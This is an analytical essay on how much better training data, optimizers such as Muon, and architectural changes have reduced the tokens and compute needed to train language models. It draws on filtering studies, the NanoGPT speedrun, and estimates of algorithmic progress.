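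Developers often mix web text with books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and code. In *DataComp-LM*, such a mixture raised the CORE score of models trained on C4, an older web dataset, by 2.2 points, but lowered the score of models trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points. Extra sources can therefore be worse than well-filtered web pages, at least on these tests. Li and colleagues still added code and mathematics, which CORE mostly doesn't cover, for their largest run.

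### Why a filtered token can teach more

Much web text teaches a model very little. If half of a dataset's tokens were menus, spam and copies of other pages, a model could learn nearly as much from the other half. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text on a large scale. A tiny set of excellent documents is less useful for training because it lacks variety.

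Bad text can also make small models worse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added pages with their words shuffled to ordinary web text. Training on the mixture made a model with 15 million parameters worse at predicting normal text. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that bad and useful text compete for the same parameters in a small model, while a large model can handle bad text with separate parts of its network.

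A filter can also raise scores by favoring the subjects that a benchmark covers, perhaps at the expense of others.

### Tokens needed to reach the same score

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the final MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, another web dataset, needed 300 billion tokens to reach that score, and the FineWeb model was still slightly below it after 350 billion. FineWeb-Edu therefore cut the tokens needed for this score by a factor of eight or nine. This factor is imprecise because the scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing and rose slowly, so a one-point difference could represent many billions of tokens.

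The comparisons in *DataComp-LM* use larger models. The table also includes Meta's models, which differ in more than their data.

| Model and data | Training tokens | MMLU (%) | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 26.3 | 38.7 |
| 7B, FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 37.3 | 41.9 |
| 7B, DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| 7B, DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 50.8 | 48.9 |
| 7B, DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 57.1 |
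| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 66.2 | 57.6 |

Training on DCLM-Baseline took half as many tokens as training on FineWeb-Edu to reach about 38% on MMLU. A model trained on 280 billion DCLM-Baseline tokens, a seventh as many as Llama 2 7B was trained on, nearly matched Llama 2 7B on CORE and beat it by five points on MMLU.

The same model also beat GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU. It has 1/25 as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on slightly fewer tokens, with about 1/28 of the compute. Another run of the same size scored 77.9% on HellaSwag, one point less than GPT-3, though the two tests may not have used the same number of sample questions. A much smaller model should have needed more tokens to match GPT-3's MMLU score, so the MMLU result is stronger evidence than any of the comparisons between commercial models that the number of tokens needed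 for that score fell.

Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU and retrained the model, its score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. It is harder to rule out that the model gained from training on text similar to test questions, because the classifier learned to select text that resembles instructions and answers.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, filtered FineWeb again, using experiments to choose the classifier's examples. They took a 1-billion-parameter model near the end of its training and trained it on another 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the candidate data. If its scores rose, they used that data as examples for the classifier. Each test took about 110 GPU-hours, instead of 1,200 for training a model from scratch. The resulting dataset has about 1 trillion English tokens. Wang and colleagues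 compared it with its predecessors by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of each:

| Test (%) | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy questions | 59.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC, hard questions | 25.2 | 34.6 | 35.7 |
| MMLU | 28.8 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| HellaSwag | 42.9 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |

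Nearly all the improvement over FineWeb is on tests of knowledge. When Wang and colleagues kept only pages that several classifiers approved, the score on the hard ARC questions rose further, to 38.3%, while scores fell to 41.4% on HellaSwag and 71.2% on PIQA.

### Data improvements compared with model improvements

An experiment published in 2026 compared progress in model recipes with progress in training data. The researchers chose one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them. The recipes ranged from GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, to Ultra-FineWeb.

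They used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and varied model size within each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget would train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer. They compared the models by score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, rather than by loss. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the older one's score.

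| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Data appears to have contributed more than three times as much to the compute savings as model recipes. But the two separate savings multiply to 44-fold, while changing both together saved only about 15-fold. The researchers found that data and recipes affected test scores largely independently, since adding one number for each dataset and one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation. Even so, the compute savings need not multiply, because the compute needed to gain a point can change as scores rise.

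The joint result therefore leaves the relative contributions of newer data and newer recipes uncertain. If newer data accounts for a 12-fold saving, newer recipes multiply that saving by only 1.25. If newer recipes account for a 3.7-fold saving, newer data multiplies it by about four. Data contributes more in both calculations, but by very different margins.

By the square-root rule for compute-optimal models, a 15-fold saving in compute corresponds to needing about a quarter as many tokens. But better text should act mainly like additional text, so newer data alone could reduce the tokens needed by a factor of up to 12.

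The experiment is also small and noisy. Its largest runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and they trained only one model for each combination in the full grid. They estimate an annual saving well below the roughly threefold saving that other researchers estimate, partly because some improvements to models matter only in larger runs.

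### What replications of GPT-2 add

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024), Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, trained a new version of the smallest model on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb and matched the original on the HellaSwag benchmark. He later matched the largest model's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. He believes OpenAI trained the largest model on about 100 billion tokens, which would mean his version used between a quarter and a third as many. If OpenAI also trained the smallest model on about 100 billion tokens, his version of that model used about a tenth as many.

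Better text explains only part of this reduction. OpenAI probably made about ten passes over a dataset of roughly 10 billion tokens, while Karpathy used new text throughout. A model learns less from repeated text, so OpenAI could have saved tokens by collecting more pages of the same quality. If so, the smallest GPT-2 model also trained on about 800 tokens per parameter. Each additional token helps very little by that point, so a replication can save many tokens just by stopping earlier.

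One analysis that allows for these differences estimates that better data cut the tokens needed by a factor of two to four over the period. That range is a judgment based on a few uncertain numbers. OpenAI never published GPT-2's token count, which could be three times higher or lower than Karpathy's figure, and the comparison relies on a single test.

Newer datasets continue to help. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) includes a public leaderboard for the time needed to train a model on eight GPUs to match the largest GPT-2 model on CORE. In March 2026, switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a factor of about 1.4. The true saving may be a little smaller, because the earlier model exceeded the target score by slightly more than the new one did.

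### Is most "algorithmic" progress really data progress?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithms", a label that covers everything else, including improvements in data, architectures and optimizers.

People who credit better training data point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but perform far better. They also cite the high scores of Microsoft's small phi models. AI companies now pay experts to write questions and worked answers for tasks they want their models to do better. If supporters of this view are right, a model as large as GPT-4 but trained on text like GPT-3's would perform much worse than GPT-4, though nobody has released such a model.

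The Qwen3 comparison is limited evidence for the effect of better data because some of the improvement must come from longer training. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2. The phi models are also limited evidence because they relied on text from a stronger model. The 2026 experiment avoids both problems because it used public datasets and gave every combination the same compute. Its results support the view that data mattered more than model recipes, but only for small models and a particular set of tests.

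The choice of tests makes a large difference. One anomaly in the experiment was that models trained on the Pile did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. The Pile is more varied, with 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code, patents and court opinions, but the ten tests mostly consist of questions in ordinary English, so patents and code help little. Tests of programming or law might have reversed the order.

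*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* selected web pages that resembled examples from ten standard benchmarks. To reach the same average score on those benchmarks, models trained on these pages needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained without the selection, and about half as much as models trained on pages chosen by the DCLM classifier. The reduction compared with no selection ranged from 10.4-fold on the easy ARC questions to 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On 39 other benchmarks, however, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the targeted pages averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for one trained on the DCLM classifier's pages.

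Some of the gains are broader. When the researchers selected pages that resembled the 39 other benchmarks, the model matched or slightly beat the one trained on the DCLM selection on the original ten. The two selections shared only 32% of their top pages, so there doesn't seem to be a single set of high-quality pages that every good filter finds.

FineWeb-Edu also changes what a model learns, because its classifier favors pages about education and history over entertainment, business and travel. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on it were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while models trained on FineWeb were generally better at predicting ordinary web pages and social media. Switching to FineWeb-Edu would therefore look like a large gain in data efficiency if measured by MMLU, but a loss if measured by how well the model predicts web text.

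The gains in knowledge are valuable, because most users would rather have a model that answers biology questions well than one that predicts forum posts well. But they are not evidence that models learn more from each token in general.

### Do large models gain less?

The effect of filtering can change as training continues. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on HellaSwag than models trained on FineWeb after 8 billion tokens, but lower on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande after 380 billion.

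The best amount of filtering also depends on compute. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best choice on the fitted trend was to keep the top 3% of tokens for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% for 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since the scaling experiments stopped near 10²² FLOP. The trend suggests that a strict filter that works well in small experiments would discard too much text in a large run.

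Better data still helps at larger training budgets, but the gains vary more between tests. For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, selecting pages with the DCLM classifier raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%. The average over ten tests, including MMLU, rose by only 1.5 points, and HellaSwag didn't improve. The same data improvements would therefore probably save less in a large model than the 12-fold saving measured with models of a few hundred million parameters, except perhaps on exam questions.

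### Trained tokens and raw tokens

A filter that keeps a tenth of the available text uses ten raw tokens for each training token, so it reduces the raw text needed only if it cuts the training tokens needed by more than a factor of ten.

Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb cut the tokens needed for almost the same MMLU score ninefold, from 350 billion to 38 billion. But FineWeb-Edu keeps only about one token in 11.5 from FineWeb, so producing those 38 billion tokens took about 440 billion tokens of source text, about a quarter more than the unfiltered model used. Filtering barely changed the HellaSwag score, so the extra source text brought no benefit there.

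Selecting pages that resemble benchmarks uses even more source text. This method reduced compute 4.7-fold by keeping 10% of tokens. Even if the whole reduction came from training on fewer tokens, a developer would need about twice as much source text as before. If it came equally from a smaller model and fewer tokens, the developer would need between four and five times as much.

These calculations assume a single pass through the data. Developers can repeat filtered text, though Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefits began to diminish after about four passes. Developers can also repeat unfiltered text, so repetition reduces the raw text needed in both cases.

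The 7-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-3 trained on about 280 billion tokens, but *DataComp-LM* provides a pool of 15.7 trillion raw tokens for runs of that size, 57 times as many. OpenAI also filtered GPT-3's web text, so these figures don't show that reaching GPT-3's score takes more raw text than it did in 2020. But a fall in training tokens is weak evidence that developers can collect less text.

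Mohri and colleagues asked which version of a dataset gives the lowest loss when text is limited but compute isn't. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and filtered it in five ways. The RefinedWeb rules, which remove spam and repetitive pages, kept 13% of the sample, and the full DCLM method kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, in some cases for many passes, and measured loss on three other collections of text.

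The unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and became the best only when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through the 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. The pages that filters discard therefore contain useful information, but extracting it takes a larger model and much more training. Part of the advantage may arise because the strictest filters left so little text in such small samples.

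Extrapolating from these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in the DCLM pool would outperform training on the RefinedWeb selection at about 10³⁰ FLOP, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing training runs. This extrapolates far beyond existing training runs, and the estimate is for loss rather than exam scores.

Long before that point, developers may have to relax their filters to get enough text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering the required educational score from 3 to 2 increases the dataset to 5.4 trillion tokens, still only about a third of Llama 3's total.

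## How much did better architectures and optimizers reduce the tokens needed?

A better architecture or optimizer doesn't discard any text, so it can reduce the raw text needed as well as the training tokens. In a public contest with small models, contributors cut the tokens needed to reach a fixed loss about 14-fold in under a year. Savings in larger experiments with well-tuned baselines are much smaller, at roughly 10% to 30% for a single change.

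### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a small language model on FineWeb until its loss on held-out FineWeb text falls to 3.28. The fastest run wins. Contestants can change the model and the training method but not the stream of tokens, so better data can't explain their gains.

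The contest started from Karpathy's 10-billion-token replication of the smallest GPT-2 model. Later token counts come from the contest's project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, and from an earlier version of that page preserved in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*.

| Version | Training time | Training tokens | Tokens relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, May 2024 | 45 minutes | 10 billion | 100% |
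| About October 2024 | under 20 minutes | 2.67 billion | 27% |
| November 2024 | 7.8 minutes | 1.7 billion | 17% |
| Early 2025 | 3 minutes | 0.73 billion | 7% |

Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer tokens, since processing speed rose only from about 220 million tokens a minute in the baseline to about 240 million in the early 2025 version.

By the scaling law from earlier sections, even an infinitely large model built with DeepMind's 2022 methods would need about 0.6 to 0.7 billion tokens to match a 124-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion. Contestants reached that level with a small model, so they must have increased what it learned from each token, not just how well it used its parameters. This estimate is rough because DeepMind's experiments used at least 5 billion tokens.

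### How contestants saved tokens

The best-known invention from the contest is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and his collaborators introduced in October 2024. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to lower the loss. The standard optimizer, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the changes to each weight matrix (a large grid of parameters) as a whole.

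A change to a matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with its own strength. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update mostly follows those few. Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal. It first averages recent gradients and scales the result so that no strength exceeds 1. It then applies this formula to every strength s five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

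Muon repeatedly applies a formula that changes a direction's strength from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A direction with strength 1 also ends at about 0.70. The model therefore learns from weak directions that would otherwise barely affect the update. The method is fast because matrix multiplication applies the formula to all the directions at once, without calculating each one. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that in this contest, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much per token as one trained with Adam, and that Muon adds less than 2% to training time.

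In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models, each layer works on the output of the layer before it. Contestants also added shortcuts that give later layers direct access to the original tokens and to the outputs of much earlier layers. One record that combined such shortcuts with two smaller changes cut the time from 10.8 to 8.2 minutes.

Some of the changes made the model larger. The baseline used one table of parameters to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Contestants split it into two tables, one for each task, and later added more for the attention layers. A table for GPT-2's vocabulary holds about 39 million parameters, but the model looks up only one row per token, so the extra tables hardly count toward the limit of 124 million active parameters. The comparison is therefore closer to fixed active size than to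 fixed total size.

Other records saved time but not tokens. Upgrading PyTorch, the software used for training, cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes.

### How much of the speedrun applies elsewhere?

By March 2026, contestants had cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the baseline. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records. Techniques taken directly from earlier papers or software accounted for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0-fold, and new inventions for only 1.6-fold. Much of the speedup therefore came from updating an old design. The second record came from changing how the model represents word order and tuning the learning rate, which suggests that the baseline was also poorly tuned.

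The 31-fold speedup reflects more than two years of progress. Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, spread the gains over the seven years since GPT-2 and estimated that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year. METR reports that a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill found a similar rate. Because the data and active model size hardly changed, the number of tokens needed probably fell at about the same rate.

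A saving of 1.6-fold a year compounds to 28-fold over seven years, but larger models probably gain less, because contestants have spent two years finding settings that suit one model size, one dataset and one target loss. Jordan himself expects some of the methods to fail at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

One early test supports this concern. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the same methods had sped up training of the small model by a factor of about 3.5. Part of the difference may come from the two tests using different measures.

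A newer version of the contest isolates the optimizer by fixing the architecture and data. Contestants start from Muon and try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes giving this task to two AI agents, which did about 10,000 training runs. Their initial target was 3,500 steps. The better agent reached 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. If every step uses the same number of tokens, the work by people and agents reduced the tokens needed by about 16% from the initial target. The agents mostly combined and tuned published methods, and when Prime Intellect required them to propose new ideas, none improved on the baseline. After Muon, further savings from the optimizer alone seem much harder to find.

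### Which innovations saved the most compute?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement in compute efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the method of representing word order, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

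Most individual changes saved less than twofold, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7-fold, but making all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. Both figures include the switch to transformers from LSTMs, older networks that process text one token at a time.

The researchers then compared LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Most of the other changes saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate for a typical notable model in 2023, gave these savings:

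| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| From OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The largest saving came from the transformer, which GPT-3 already used. The next largest came from the Chinchilla correction, which saves compute by using more tokens. Everything else together gave a 2.6-fold compute saving, and GPT-3 already had several of those features. By this accounting, architectures and optimizers did little to reduce the tokens needed between 2020 and 2023.

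The large figures are uncertain. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter. The extrapolation to 2023 therefore spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also note that researchers have spent far more effort learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two. The study leaves out Muon and other methods introduced after 2023.

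If the pattern is right, annual rates of "algorithmic progress" can be misleading. When developers keep the same transformer design but train larger models every year, efficiency appears to improve each year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but not relative to the previous year's transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by 63% a year by the first measure and 0% by the second.

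### Muon in larger models

Researchers at Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that the Muon optimizer was about twice as efficient as Adam in compute-optimal training, a result cited in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the saving as reaching the same loss in about half the training steps, which would halve the tokens at a fixed model size. If developers also re-optimized the model's size, the token saving would be only about 29%, under the rule that the optimal number of tokens grows with the square root of compute.

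Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. According to the model's technical report, the company aimed to increase token efficiency, the amount a model learns from each token, because high-quality human text is limited. With plain Muon, attention scores sometimes grew until training became unstable, so Moonshot added a step that limits them. It also used a language model to rephrase some knowledge and mathematics text, which worked better than repeating the original.

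Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4. Their choices are evidence that Muon works at large scale, but measuring how many tokens it saves would take a matching run with AdamW. Developers may also value Muon because it needs half as much memory as Adam to keep track of past gradients.

Controlled comparisons have found smaller savings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested ten carefully tuned optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained at one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio. The best alternatives, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times for the largest. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

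Poor tuning of AdamW explains part of the difference. Some earlier studies also compared optimizers partway through training, but Wen and colleagues found that the ranking can reverse by the end, when the learning rate falls.

Another test suggests the advantage is also small in a larger model. In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle trained 4.7-billion-parameter models with each optimizer at several learning rates. The best loss was 2.243 with AdamW and 2.237 with Muon. If the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the scaling law would equate that difference to roughly 8% more tokens. This conversion is approximate, partly because Lingle adjusted the number of steps for Muon.

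These results conflict with Moonshot's estimate of a twofold saving, and the disagreement isn't settled. The two groups used different models, data and tuning. Widespread use of Muon doesn't show that the larger estimate is right, because even a saving of about 10% would be worthwhile in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Canon layers

The 30% token saving that *Physics of Language Models* reports comes from a small addition called a Canon layer. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which is an elaborate way to find out what the previous word was. A Canon layer simply mixes each token's internal representation, h, with those of the three tokens before it:

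h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

The model learns the weights w during training. Adding Canon layers at four points in every transformer layer increases the parameter count by at most 0.15% and slows each training step by about 2% to 3%.

At Meta, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained models with and without Canon layers on the same text in the same order. Those with Canon layers also used a modified method of representing word order.

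| Parameters and training tokens | MMLU without Canon (%) | MMLU with Canon (%) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

The saving is the reduction in tokens needed to match the ordinary model's final score. When a model is already heavily trained, a large saving can correspond to a modest gain in capability, and the largest saving here came with the smallest gain in score. Doubling the training tokens of the ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model raised its score by only one point, so even a small improvement matched the effect of hundreds of billions of extra tokens.

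A poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the saving, because Allen-Zhu tried at least two learning rates for every model, and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model beat Nvidia's model of the same size trained on the same data. But the saving was measured on MMLU rather than loss, and three model sizes are too few to show whether it lasts at larger scale. In gated linear attention, an alternative to the transformer's usual attention, the saving from Canon layers fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 24% at 8 billion.

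Small experiments can also miss useful changes. In an earlier study with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. The benefit became clear only with at least ten times as many tokens and better data, though Allen-Zhu can't tell which of the two was responsible.

The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers also matched the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ten tests, after training on about 1/15 as many tokens. Canon layers explain only a factor of about 1.4, and the ordinary model scored nearly as well. Most of the 15-fold difference must come from other causes, such as better data and the small benefit of the last several trillion tokens in Llama's training.

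### Less than tenfold, or much more?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut training compute by less than tenfold since 2018. He excludes the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. His estimate combines a two- to threefold saving from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold from five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps twofold from methods they left out. He counts better data and more efficient hardware use separately.

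Byrnes checked his estimate against Karpathy's nanochat. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), reported that the training cost had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, a factor of 600, and that many recent improvements came from the speedrun. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of hardware 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that his view is possible.

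A commenter replied that public evidence points to much larger gains. They listed many methods used by DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and noted that Muon alone might give a twofold saving. They also compared three families of models, none of which had learned from a stronger model, and found that DeepMind's Gopher models reached the same HellaSwag scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia with about a tenth of the compute.

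The Gopher comparison is weak evidence for better algorithms. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain its lead. Gopher is also the oldest of the three models, so the comparison shows differences between developers rather than improvement in methods over time.

The list of untested methods is a better objection, but it doesn't justify multiplying their savings together. Some of the methods help with long documents or with training after the main run, and others keep training stable. Gundlach and colleagues also found that savings overlap, and Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW may be closer to 1.1-fold than twofold. But the Canon results show that small experiments can miss real improvements, and AI companies don't publish all their methods. The speedrun's 28-fold saving since GPT-2 is also well above Byrnes's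 limit, though it applies to a small model that contestants have optimized intensively.

For large models, Byrnes's estimate seems to fit the evidence better, and the saving in tokens is probably smaller than the saving in compute. Mixture-of-experts models mainly reduce the compute spent on each token. Excluding their contribution, Byrnes's figures imply that the compute needed has fallen to about a third since 2018. If that entire reduction came from using fewer tokens at a fixed model size, a run that once needed 3 trillion tokens would now need about 1 trillion.

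## Has data efficiency improved more slowly than compute efficiency?

Published estimates of improvement are mostly lower for data efficiency than for compute efficiency, but this doesn't show that researchers have made less progress with data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a compute saving usually combines savings in both. Comparing the parameter saving with the token saving is more informative. The main study that separates them for language models found that data efficiency improved much faster than parameter efficiency, but its method of dividing the gains is unreliable.

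### Why data efficiency trails by arithmetic

Suppose a year of research makes each parameter and each training token as useful as 1.5 were before. A developer can then reach the same loss with two-thirds as many parameters and two-thirds as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so it falls to four-ninths of what it was. Compute efficiency has grown 2.25-fold and data efficiency only 1.5-fold, even though researchers improved the use of parameters and data equally.

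Ho and colleagues write the general relation as

g_C = g_N + g_D,

where g_C, g_N and g_D are the growth rates of compute efficiency, parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so in the example 0.81 = 0.405 + 0.405. Data efficiency can keep pace with compute efficiency only if parameter efficiency stands still, and can overtake it only if parameter efficiency falls.

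The relation assumes that developers choose the best model size again after each improvement. If they keep the size fixed, data efficiency can't lag behind compute efficiency. The relation also leaves out changes in how developers balance size against tokens, such as the Chinchilla correction.

### Estimating effective data and effective parameters

Ho and colleagues collected results for language models published between 2012 and 2023, and had enough information to analyze 231 of them. They used each model's publication date, parameter count, dataset size and loss on one of three standard text collections. Two of the collections, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles, and the third is the Penn Treebank. They used at most three models from each paper to keep a few papers from dominating the results.

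They then added time to DeepMind's scaling law. In their version, a model with N parameters and D training tokens has effective parameters and effective data that grow exponentially with its publication date, even if N and D stay the same. The predicted loss is

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt),

where t is the number of years since a reference date. The constant a is the rate at which the size term shrinks each year at a fixed model size, and b is the rate at which the data term shrinks at a fixed dataset size. The formula has no E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the researchers couldn't estimate it well from their data.

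They divide b by β, which measures how much the data term shrinks when a developer adds tokens, to get the growth rate of effective data. If a year of research lowers the data term as much as doubling the dataset would, effective data has doubled. Dividing a by α likewise gives the growth rate of effective parameters.

Ho and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They don't report separate doubling times for data and parameters, but the constants in an appendix imply them. With b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, effective data grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every 9 months. With a = 0.004 and α = 0.068, effective parameters grew by only 6% a year and would take 12 years to double. By these figures, nearly all the improvement in compute efficiency came from needing less data.

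Ho and colleagues revised their numbers for the NeurIPS version of their paper later in 2024. The constants in their preferred model now imply that effective data doubled every 6.6 months and that effective parameters shrank by about 1% a year. In the same model, the compute needed for a given capability halved every 6.1 months. The abstract still gives a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is a rounded figure that reflects many versions of the model.

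### How much of the improvement came from data efficiency?

Ho and colleagues also divided the difference in predicted performance between pairs of models into four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Each cause's share depends on the order in which the older model's values are changed to the newer one's. They therefore averaged the shares over every possible order, a method from game theory called Shapley values.

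| Comparison | More parameters (%) | More data (%) | Parameter efficiency (%) | Data efficiency (%) | Data efficiency, revised version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 43.8 |
| 2012 recurrent network to 2018 transformer | 40.8 | 26.3 | 3.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 48.6 | 32.4 | 2.1 | 16.8 | 24.4 |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8 | 35.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
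| 2018 transformer to Gopher | 56.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 12.9 |

Data efficiency accounts for 16.8% of the improvement from the 2012 network to GPT-3, and parameter efficiency accounts for 2.1%. The revised table omits parameter efficiency because its share is almost always zero. Both versions of the table contradict the idea that data efficiency lagged behind.

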